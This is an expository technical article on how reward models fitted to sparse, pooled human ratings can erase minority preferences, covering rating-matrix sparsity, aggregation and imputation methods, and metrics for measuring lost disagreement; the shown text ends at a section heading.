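# Do reward models trained on sparse, pooled ratings preserve minority preferences?

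## How ratings from many people become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI system's outputs. Developers fit it to the judgments of human raters, then use its scores to train the system or to choose among its answers. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all used some version of this process. Usually each rater judges only a small share of the items, and developers combine all the judgments regardless of who gave them. The question is whether a model trained on such data preserves the pattern of disagreement among raters (who disagrees with whom, on which items and how strongly) or only the average view.

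Overall accuracy does not show whether a reward model preserves minority preferences. Suppose that ninety of a hundred raters always prefer the shorter of two answers and ten always prefer the longer. A model that scores short answers higher predicts 90% of all judgments correctly but gets every judgment by those ten people wrong. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all hundred raters, accuracy would still be 90%, but the errors would do much less harm because the model would not go against anyone's preferences every time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models captured majority preferences well but systematically mispredicted minority raters. Developers can easily miss this problem because, as Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) point out in *MixDPO*, an average over all comparisons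 counts each group of raters in proportion to the comparisons it supplied, so poor results for a small group hardly change the average.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it in two steps. First, crowdworkers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the combined comparisons. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. In early experiments, raters chose among four responses at a time, but pairs later became the norm. Some developers collect ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. For HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, raters graded each response from 0 to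 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024).

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is then a logistic function, $\sigma$, of the difference between the two scores:

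$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. As the gap between the scores grows, the predicted chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response approaches 1. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. A score is therefore not an absolute measure of approval.

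Developers choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For $m$ comparisons, with $y_i^{+}$ the response that the rater preferred and $y_i^{-}$ the other one, this means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

The formula has no term for the rater.

Take one pair on which 80 of 100 raters prefer $A$, and call the score gap $d$. The average loss is $-0.8\ln\sigma(d) - 0.2\ln\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.8$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, which gives $d = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. (A real reward model shares its parameters across many prompts and will only approximate this on any single pair.)

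Eighty people who firmly prefer $A$ and twenty who firmly prefer $B$ produce that gap of 1.39, and so do a hundred identical people who waver and pick $A$ four times in five. The fitted scores therefore preserve the size of the split but not whether it includes a minority with a settled preference. When raters differ over more than two responses, the pooled scores are related to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

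Training against the scores can then magnify the split. A developer who generates both answers and keeps the higher-scoring one will give all hundred people $A$. Reinforcement learning is less extreme in principle, because developers usually add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to write $A$ and $B$, a model trained to the optimum writes $A$ with odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to one. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are four to one, which matches the raters' split. Imai and colleagues give 0.1 as a common default in direct preference optimization, a related method that fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million, to one. Real training runs move toward this optimum but do not reach it.

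### The rating matrix and how empty it is

The raw data can be arranged in a rating matrix, a table with one row per rater and one column per item. Each cell holds that rater's judgment of that item, or is empty if the rater didn't judge it. In most real datasets nearly all the cells are empty. For example, raters for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) marked texts as offensive, maybe offensive or not offensive. The corpus has 45,223 texts, 304 raters and three ratings per text (Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues, 2023, *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*). Its matrix therefore has 13.7 million cells, of which about 136,000, or 1%, hold a rating.

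Datasets built for reward models look much the same. MultiPref, a set of response pairs with four ratings each, has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, by the count of Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*. HelpSteer2 has three to five ratings per item from about 1,000 raters. Its successor, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, drew on more than 6,400. Dividing ratings per item by the number of raters gives the share of cells that hold a judgment:

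| Dataset | Raters | Ratings per item | Cells with a rating | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry (densely rated part) | 100 | 50 | 50% | Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2023 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 18 | 3–4 | 17–22% | Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2023 |
| Stanford Politeness | 219 | 5 | 2.3% | Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2023 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 4 | 1.8% | Kaufmann and colleagues |
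| SBIC | 304 | 3 | 1.0% | Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2023 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | 3.41 on average | 0.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 3–5 | under 0.1% | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |

The Social Chemistry figure is an outlier because the dataset's creators collected fifty extra ratings on texts that had already proved controversial. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) assembled 46 datasets with individual ratings and cut each to at most 10,000 texts and 500 raters. After those cuts, Social Chemistry was the only dataset with more than ten ratings per text.

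Sparse ratings make it hard to learn who disagrees with whom, because two raters can only be seen to disagree on items they have both judged. The average SBIC rater judged about 450 texts, but if the assignments were spread evenly, would share only about three of them with any one other rater. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with HelpSteer2, where individual raters rarely had a common set of items, and chose their agreement statistic accordingly. RLHF datasets are typically even sparser, with only one rating per pair, so they can't show whether people disagree about a given pair.

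Many datasets also don't identify who gave each rating. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or merge several ratings into one label. Nvidia first released HelpSteer2 with only averaged scores and added the individual ratings later. *PEARL* (2026) lists no rater identities for Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data, but PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 participants' ratings of chatbot responses, and the volunteer-built OpenAssistant dataset do include them. Commercial developers disclose less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of their published reports, found that Google describes training Gemini's reward models on preference data but doesn't say how much data it used or how it screened the raters.

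Datasets that do identify raters often contain few ratings from each person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) filtered two such datasets to keep users with at least five preference pairs and prompts on which tastes plausibly differ. After filtering, the median user had 7 pairs in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 22 in PRISM. In a newer dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the 3,603 raters made a median of 67 comparisons each.

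### Pooling, aggregation and imputation

Developers can treat several judgments on the same item in different ways, and the choice matters for dissenters. Suppose three raters compare $A$ and $B$, and two choose $A$ while one chooses $B$.

Pooling keeps all three judgments as separate training examples but drops the raters' identities. The dissenting vote still narrows the best-fitting reward gap, to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

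Aggregation merges the judgments before training. Under majority vote, the pair becomes a single win for $A$, as if all three raters had agreed. The loss on that example keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so only other pairs and the limits of training restrain the gap. With numerical ratings, developers often take the mean instead, so grades of 4, 4 and 1 become a 3, which no rater gave. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, call majority vote the standard practice for reward models and trained models both ways to compare them. Aggregation is older than reward models. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) reviews hate-speech datasets and counts 48 that use a simple majority and 9 that discard items on which raters disagreed.

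Imputation fills the empty cells with predicted judgments. For an SBIC text, it would predict how the other 301 raters would have answered, so that one can compute a soft label (the share of raters who gave each answer) over the whole pool. Lowmanstone and colleagues proposed this in 2023 because a rater who never saw a text otherwise has no influence on its label. However, about 99% of the filled-in matrix would be model predictions, and on SBIC those predictions noticeably shifted the soft labels.

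### Minorities and mistakes

The word "minority" has two senses in this literature. A demographic minority is a group that makes up a small share of the raters or of the population. An opinion minority consists of people whose judgments differ from those of most raters. The two may overlap, but someone from a small demographic group can agree with the majority on every item, and a dissenter can come from the largest group. Lowmanstone and colleagues (2026) study opinion minorities. They measure a rater's dissent as the share of a text's other raters who gave a different answer, averaged over the texts the rater judged. On the 80/20 pair above, someone who chose $B$ would score 80/99, or 0.81, and someone who chose $A$ would score 0.20.

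This measure needs overlapping ratings that identify which rater gave each one, but no personal information about the raters. Studying demographic minorities also requires data on raters' personal traits, which is scarce. According to *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), researchers often release only merged labels or leave out raters' characteristics.

Some dissent is error. Xu and colleagues separate genuine variation in judgment from labels that raters gave for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. This distinction is hard to apply to sparse data. If three raters hold identical views on a yes-or-no question but each independently makes a mistake one time in ten, they will split two to one on 27% of items. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three ratings per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split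 in its data could reflect one person misreading the post. Telling error from real disagreement takes many ratings from the same person, because someone with a different view dissents in the same direction on similar items, while a careless rater dissents at random. Zhang and colleagues instead read samples of disputed pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to taste and unclear prompts.

Quality control often skips this step. In HelpSteer2, Nvidia's contractor removed ratings from people who "consistently had low agreement with others", a description that also fits people with minority opinions. The team then kept the three most similar ratings per item and dropped items whose remaining helpfulness grades differed by more than two points. Filtering removed about half of all ratings and raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that gain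 surely came from catching careless work, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences can also stem from individual preference. HelpSteer3-Preference used a similar filter and dropped items with large remaining disagreement, partly for being "overly subjective".

### Predicting the empty cells

The classic tool for imputation is matrix factorization, which engineers developed for recommending products and films. It describes each rater $i$ by a short list of numbers $u_i$ and each item $j$ by a list $v_j$ of the same length, and predicts the rating as

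$$\hat{R}_{ij} = \mu + b_i + c_j + u_i \cdot v_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_i$ allows for a harsh or lenient rater, and $c_j$ allows for an item that everyone rates high or low. The last term captures how raters disagree. If one of the numbers in the lists tracks tolerance for crude jokes, it will push predictions for a crude joke in opposite directions for raters with opposite signs on it. An algorithm finds all these numbers by reducing the error on the cells that hold ratings. With eight numbers per list, SBIC would need about 364,000 numbers in total but has only 136,000 ratings, so practitioners add a penalty that pulls the lists toward zero unless the ratings support larger values. For a rater with few ratings, this shrinks the last term and moves the prediction toward the averages. Lowmanstone and colleagues tried several variants in 2023, including kernel matrix factorization,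 which replaces the simple product with a more flexible function, and neural collaborative filtering, which uses a neural network.

How reliable the filled-in values are depends on why the cells were empty. Following Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s, statisticians distinguish three situations.

- Ratings are missing completely at random when gaps have nothing to do with the raters or their views, as when a platform assigns each text to three raters by lottery. The ratings that exist are then a fair, if small, sample of those that do not.
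- They are missing at random given observed traits when gaps depend only on something on record. Older raters might finish fewer items, while among raters of the same age the gaps are unrelated to opinion. An analyst who knows everyone's age can correct for this by giving older raters' answers more weight.
- They are missing not at random when a gap depends on what the judgment would have been. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters would call a text offensive, and half of those 30 find it so unpleasant that they skip it. The data then show 15 out of 85, or 18%, instead of 30%.

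Weighting by age would not fix the last case, and neither would collecting more ratings in the same way. Researchers generally cannot tell from the ratings alone which case applies, because the evidence they need is in the missing ratings, but they can sometimes tell from how the ratings were collected. A filter that deletes ratings for disagreeing with the others, like the one in HelpSteer2, creates data missing not at random even if the original assignment was completely random.

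## How the loss of disagreement is measured

A model trained on people's judgments might preserve four things: how much people disagree about each item, what each rater or group thinks, who disagrees with whom, and the variety of answers a system gives after training. Each has its own measures, and a method can do well on one while failing on another.

In a small example, ten raters say whether each of ten comments is offensive. They all agree on five of the comments. On the other five, the same three raters always disagree with the other seven. Half of the 100 answers are then hidden completely at random. An analyst could fill in the hidden answers in two simple ways.

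- Majority filling puts the item's majority answer in every empty cell.
- Random filling draws each missing answer from the item's true split. On a contested item, an empty cell gets the majority's answer with a 70% chance and the minority's with a 30% chance.

Both methods have an advantage here that they would not have in practice, because the analyst knows the true split. If the analyst had only the five visible answers per contested item, the minority view would appear to be the majority view on one item in twelve.

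### The amount of disagreement on each item

The disagreement rate is the share of an item's ratings that differ from its majority answer. On a contested item, the true rate is 30%. The lottery hides about half of the dissenting answers, and majority filling replaces them with the majority answer, so the expected rate falls to 15%. Random filling keeps the rate at 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points on any one item.

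Variance also reflects how far apart the ratings are. For yes-or-no answers with a dissenting share $d$, the variance is $d(1-d)$, which falls from 0.21 to about 0.13 when $d$ drops from 30% to 15%. On longer scales, variance and the disagreement rate can move in opposite directions. When Lowmanstone and colleagues used neural collaborative filtering to fill in missing SBIC ratings in 2023, the average variance fell by 0.044 while the disagreement rate rose by 0.044. This can happen when many small departures from the majority answer replace a few large ones.

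Other measures compare whole soft labels. Let $p_c$ be the share of people who give answer $c$, and $q_c$ the share in the filled matrix or in a model's prediction. Two common distances are total variation (TV) and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c-q_c| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one soft label into the other. It is 0.15 between the true 70/30 split and the 85/15 split that majority filling leaves. KL divergence between the same splits is 0.072. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) includes two measures related to total variation. Manhattan distance omits total variation's factor of one half, so it is 0.30 here, and the soft Brier score adds up the squared differences, which gives 0.045.

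The direction of KL divergence matters. If a model predicts the majority answer with certainty, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, because the model gives no probability to something that 30% of people said. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is only 0.36. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses the first form because the two behave very differently when people's answers cluster around more than one option. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both soft labels with their midpoint $m=\frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

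$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Some papers report the square root of the divergence instead. One is *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), which introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 ratings per item. Readers need to know which measure a paper uses, because in the example the divergence is 0.016 and its square root is 0.13.

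The distance between the predicted and actual distributions can be small even when the model misses an opinion entirely. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of a group that splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model gives no weight to the answer chosen by one person in ten.

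None of these distances takes account of the order of answers on a rating scale. Wasserstein distance does, by adding up the differences between cumulative shares:

$$W(p,q)=\sum_k \Big|\sum_{c\le k}(p_c-q_c)\Big|$$

If a model moves 30% of raters from a grade of 5 to a grade of 4, the Wasserstein distance is 0.3. If it moves them from 5 to 1, the distance is 1.2. Total variation is 0.3 in both cases because it ignores how far the grades move. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting disagreement that used Wasserstein distance for rating scales and Manhattan distance for unordered labels. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, which Rizzi and colleagues (2024) found to behave counterintuitively.

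Comparing average ratings is a much weaker test than comparing distributions. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reproduce a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. A model could come close to people's average purchases and still be further from the real distribution of purchases than a baseline that used the same pooled distribution for every condition.

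**Entropy and calibration.** Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, is zero when everyone agrees and highest when answers are evenly split. Entropy correlation measures whether a model is more uncertain about the items on which people disagree more. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) uses the entropy calibration error, which is the absolute difference between the model's entropy and people's, $|H(q)-H(p)|$, averaged over items.

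In the example, a model that predicts 85/15 on every contested item and unanimity on the rest halves the minority's share, but it has a perfect entropy correlation because it still ranks every contested item above every uncontested one. The entropy calibration error does show the loss, because entropy on a contested item falls from 0.88 to 0.61 bits. However, neither measure would show an error if the model swapped the two sides and predicted 30/70 instead of 70/30.

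Calibration asks whether predicted shares match real ones on average. A common method puts items with similar predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the average human share. This too can miss a serious failure. Over all ten items, the average dissenting share is 15%. A model that predicts 15% dissent on every item is therefore perfectly calibrated but has no idea which items are contested. To detect this, Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, also computes resolution, which measures how far the real shares in each bin differ from the overall average:

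$$\mathrm{RES}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_b n_b\,(\bar h_{b,c}-\bar h_c)^2$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$, $\bar h_{b,c}$ is the average human share for answer $c$ in that bin, and $\bar h_c$ is the same average over all $n$ items. The model that always predicts 15% puts every item in one bin, so its resolution is zero.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define a version for sets of reward models. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer $y_1$, and $\hat p$ the weighted share of reward models in the set that score $y_1$ higher. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

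$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)-p^*(x,y_1,y_2))^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

A single reward model ranks one response above the other, so $\hat p$, its estimate of the share of people who prefer the first response, is always 0 or 1. On a pair that splits people 70/30, its squared error is at least 0.09. Two reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can bring the error to zero. Halpern and colleagues propose a way to train such sets of models.

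### Accuracy for each rater or group

Let $T_i$ be the set of rater $i$'s judgments held back for testing. The error rate for that rater is

$$e_i=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{j\in T_i}\mathbf{1}[\hat R_{ij}\ne R_{ij}]$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the real judgment, $\hat R_{ij}$ the predicted one, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. For numerical ratings, researchers usually replace this with the absolute or squared difference, scaled so that they can compare datasets with different rating scales.

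Majority filling gets every filled cell right on uncontested items and 70% right on contested ones, for an overall accuracy of 85%. Its accuracy is 100% for the majority raters, but for the three minority raters it is 50% overall and 0% on contested items. Random filling is right on a contested item with probability $0.7\times 0.7+0.3\times 0.3=0.58$, so its overall accuracy is lower, at 79%. Its accuracy is 85% for the majority and 65% for the minority.

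Which method looks better therefore depends on how one combines the accuracies of the groups, where $A_g$ is the accuracy for group $g$. Majority filling scores higher when groups are weighted by their number of judgments, 85% to 79%. Both methods score 75% when the two groups are weighted equally. Random filling has the higher worst-group accuracy, $\min_g A_g$, at 65% to 50%. It also has the smaller majority-minority gap, $A_{\text{maj}}-A_{\text{min}}$, at 20 points to 50.

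Predicting individual raters' labels is not enough if the final score still averages over everyone. The 2025 competition had a track for predicting each rater's own label, and scored yes-or-no answers by the share of raters mispredicted on each item, averaged over items. On irony data from 506 raters, a baseline that always gave the most common label had an error rate of 31.6% and tied for second place. Only the winning system, at 28.9%, did significantly better. When systems predicted soft labels for the same data, the equivalent baseline came eighth. The test sets also contained no raters who were new to the systems, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge.

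Soft labels also need a breakdown by group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these two percentages still predicts the overall 50/50 split exactly. The total variation distance between its predictions and the actual preferences is zero for the whole population but 0.6 within each group.

Researchers have to identify dissenters in the ratings before they can measure errors for an opinion minority. If they use the same ratings for both steps, one careless answer can make a rater look both more dissenting and harder to predict. To avoid this, Lowmanstone and colleagues (2026) measured each rater's dissent on the training ratings and the prediction error on held-out ratings, then related the two in a regression.

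### Who disagrees with whom

If the 15 dissenting answers in the example had come from different people on each item instead of the same three, every contested item would still split 70/30, and every measure of the amount of disagreement would be the same. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same preference shares, so nobody can recover the real mixture from the shares alone. Measuring the structure of disagreement requires data that link each person's answers across items.

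One such measure is the agreement between two raters, the share of items on which they give the same answer. On contested items, the true answers of two minority raters always match, and those of a minority rater and a majority rater never do. After majority filling, both agreement rates average 50%, so each of the three minority raters is no closer to the other two than to the majority.

After random filling, the minority group is still faintly detectable, because a minority rater agrees with another minority rater 55% of the time and with a majority rater 40% of the time.

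Correlations between items also measure the loss of disagreement. Two items are positively correlated when raters who call one comment "offensive" tend to call the other "offensive" too. With dissent coded as 1, the true correlation between any two contested items is 1, because the same people dissent on both. In a large pool with the same proportions, it falls to 0.41 after majority filling and 0.25 after random filling. The link survives only where random selection left both of a person's answers visible, which is a quarter of cases. Random filling gives the lower correlation because its draws also add unrelated variation.

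Researchers can also run a clustering algorithm and check whether it recovers the original opinion groups. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of raters that two groupings treat alike, either by putting both people together or by separating them. An algorithm that put all ten raters in one group would still score 24 out of 45, or 53%. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting the score expected by chance:

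$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}{1-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

It gives that useless grouping a score of 0, and a perfect one a score of 1.

The table compares the two methods. Accuracy refers to the filled cells, and the other rows to the whole completed matrix.

| Measure | Real answers | Majority filling | Random filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting share, contested items | 30% | 15% | 30% |
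| Accuracy, all raters | – | 85% | 79% |
| Accuracy, majority raters | – | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy, minority raters | – | 50% | 65% |
| Accuracy, minority raters, contested items | – | 0% | 30% |
| Agreement of two minority raters, contested items | 100% | 50% | 55% |
| Agreement of a minority and a majority rater, contested items | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Correlation between two contested items | 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

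This loss is avoidable even with the missing answers. An analyst who knew that all five contested items split the raters into the same two groups could identify a dissenter from one visible answer to any of them. The analyst could then correctly fill in about 94% of the minority's hidden answers on those items, though real datasets are much sparser and noisier.

Simulated survey answers can fail in the same way as random filling, by matching the distribution of answers to each question but losing the correlations between questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared simulated respondents with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. One baseline drew every answer independently from the real distribution for that question. It scored 0.997 out of 1 for the distributions but only 0.011 for the correlations. Real answers from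 100 of the employees scored 0.996 and 0.923 on the same two measures.

Language models can also give answers that are more strongly correlated than people's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 37 models on questionnaires meant to measure separate traits. On average, 67% of the pairs of traits failed a standard test of distinctness, compared with 33% for people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites other studies in which models answered too consistently. A good measure therefore has to penalize correlations that are too strong as well as those that are too weak.

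Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, do this by calculating the correlation between every pair of questions, once for people and once for a model. Write these correlations as two lists, $u^{\text{true}}$ and $u^{\text{sim}}$, each with $n$ entries. The correlation between the lists shows whether the model gets the pattern right, and the root mean square error shows whether it also gets the strength right:

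$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}(u^{\text{true}},u^{\text{sim}}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(u_k^{\text{true}}-u_k^{\text{sim}})^2}$$

They applied this to the World Values Survey and two ways of making Phi-3, a small language model, answer like members of ten demographic groups. Fine-tuning on posts from each group generally matched the real answers to individual questions better than describing the group in the prompt, but it matched the pattern of correlations between answers less well ($\rho=0.09$ against 0.16). Both methods failed badly on this pattern, since two random halves of the real data gave 0.999 and shuffled data gave about zero. These correlations use group averages, so they don't show whether individual people's answers to different questions are correlated.

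### What the trained system produces

Even when a reward model represents a split among raters correctly, training against its scores can magnify the split. If raters divide 70/30 between two responses that the starting model writes equally often, training to the optimum with $\beta=0.1$ leaves the minority's response appearing about 0.02% of the time. Researchers therefore also need to measure the trained model's outputs.

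Which measure is appropriate depends on what the system is supposed to do. If its answers should occur as often as people hold them, total variation or KL divergence between output frequencies and human shares will do. Xu and colleagues call this pluralism fidelity. If each answer should instead present the range of opinion, Wu and Bodhwani suggest two ratios. With $O_H$ the set of views that people support and $O_M$ the set that the model presents,

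$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|} \qquad\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Coverage falls when the model leaves out a view, and validity falls when it invents one that nobody holds.

A system might also let users ask for a particular perspective. Changing its answers on request is not enough, since the change could follow a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether the answers move toward those of the real group:

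$$\text{gain}=D(a,h)-D(b,h)$$

Here $D$ is a distance between distributions, such as total variation. The distributions are $a$ for the model's normal answers, $b$ for its answers when a user asks for the group's perspective, and $h$ for the group's real answers. A positive gain means the request brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

A system can match the shares of people who prefer each response without giving each person what they want. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a system designed for it. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer another, and each person gains 1 from their preferred response and 0 from the other. If the system always gives the majority's response, minority regret is 1. If it gives the minority's response 30% of the time, minority regret falls to 0.7, but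 the share of all people who get their preferred response falls from 70% to 58%. Minority regret would be 0 if the system gave each person their own preferred response.

The result can also depend on how researchers obtain a model's answers. Wu and Bodhwani warn that three measures are not interchangeable: the probabilities a model assigns to answer options, the answers it writes, and the percentages it estimates when asked.

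### Why a majority label cannot reveal the loss

Developers often test a model on items it has not seen, using the majority answer as the correct label. In the example, a model that predicts 70/30 on contested items, one that predicts 85/15 and one that predicts 100/0 all choose the majority answer every time, so all three get 100% accuracy. Accuracy can't show whether a model has preserved minority preferences, because the test labels record only the majority answer.

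Measuring calibration against the majority label makes matters worse. The usual measure, expected calibration error, puts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that are correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b|$$

The model that predicts 100/0 is always certain and always counted as correct, so its error is zero. The model that predicts the true split is only 70% confident on contested items but is counted as correct on all of them, so its error over the ten items is 0.15.

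Kohli found the same reversal in a real experiment. The task, on 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained one set of small language models on majority labels and another on soft labels from all 100 raters. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76.9% and 77.8%. The majority-trained models had a lower expected calibration error, 0.036 compared with 0.098. But the models trained on soft labels matched the full range of human answers better, with a KL divergence of 0.136 instead of 0.226 and an entropy correlation of 0.64 instead of 0.49.

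Label smoothing is an inexpensive alternative to collecting many ratings. It takes some probability away from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all possible answers. It reduced KL divergence to 0.175 at best, but entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 because the model became less certain about everything without learning where people disagree.

Testing on individual judgments instead of majority labels helps only if the analyst looks beyond overall accuracy. When a share $s$ of raters holds the majority view, always predicting that view is right with probability $s$. Drawing at random from the true split is right with probability $s^2+(1-s)^2$, which is never higher. Choosing an imputation method by accuracy can therefore favor the one that removes the most dissent. Statisticians can also check confidence-interval coverage, which is how often intervals calculated from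 the imputed data contain the true value.

### Noise in soft labels from a few raters

Soft labels represent the minority only if they are accurate, and most datasets have only three to five ratings per item. Suppose that 30% of a large population would dissent on an item. Three randomly chosen raters will all give the majority's answer 34% of the time. In another 22% of cases, at least two will be dissenters, so the minority will look like the majority. With five raters, these figures are 17% and 16%.

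The table shows how the noise shrinks as the number of ratings grows. Its last two columns come from Kohli, who trained models on soft labels from random subsets of the 100 raters. The columns give the improvement over majority-label training as a percentage of the improvement from using all 100 raters.

| Ratings per item | Chance that a 70/30 item looks unanimous | Standard error of the dissenting share | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
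|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 26 points | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 17% | 20 points | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 3% | 14 points | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 10 points | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 6 points | 98% | 98% |

Three ratings per item are more useful for training than their noise suggests, because a model can average out errors over many similar items. KL divergence improves quickly because it depends mostly on the majority's share, which is easier to estimate, while entropy correlation also depends on the size of the minorities. Kohli found a similar difference on DICES, a dataset of safety judgments about chatbot conversations, where three ratings gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Both experiments used all the available ratings to decide when to stop training, so a project with only three ratings per item would probably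 do somewhat worse. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017), which had about 1,000 ratings per item, found that soft labels from 15 or 20 raters were already close to those from the whole crowd.

Noise in sparse labels is a bigger problem when researchers use the labels for testing. In ChaosNLI, the entropy of three-rater labels correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of the full 100-rater labels. A model that predicted the 100-rater entropies perfectly would therefore score 0.44 if researchers tested it against three ratings per item.

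Sparse labels also make people look more united than they are. When people split 70/30 on an item, labels from three raters have an average entropy of 0.58 bits, compared with 0.88 for the whole population. Variance is also underestimated unless analysts divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$.

Squared error has a different bias, which Halpern and colleagues note for pairwise calibration. If $p$ is the share observed among $n$ random raters, the expected error is

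$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]=(\hat p-p^*)^2+\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}$$

When 70% of people prefer one response in a pair but only three raters judge it, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.07 against the average of their ratings, because three raters are a small sample. That is about three times the error from predicting 85%, which is 0.0225 when measured against the true split. Sampling adds the same expected amount to the error of every model tested on the same items, so squared error still ranks models correctly if there are enough items.

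Total variation does not have this protection. Suppose that 15% of people would dissent on every item and each test label comes from three raters. A model that predicts no dissent will be 0.15 away from the test labels on average, while a model that correctly predicts 15% will be 0.18 away, so the first model would score better even though it leaves out the minority.

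## Theory of what a pooled reward model learns when raters differ

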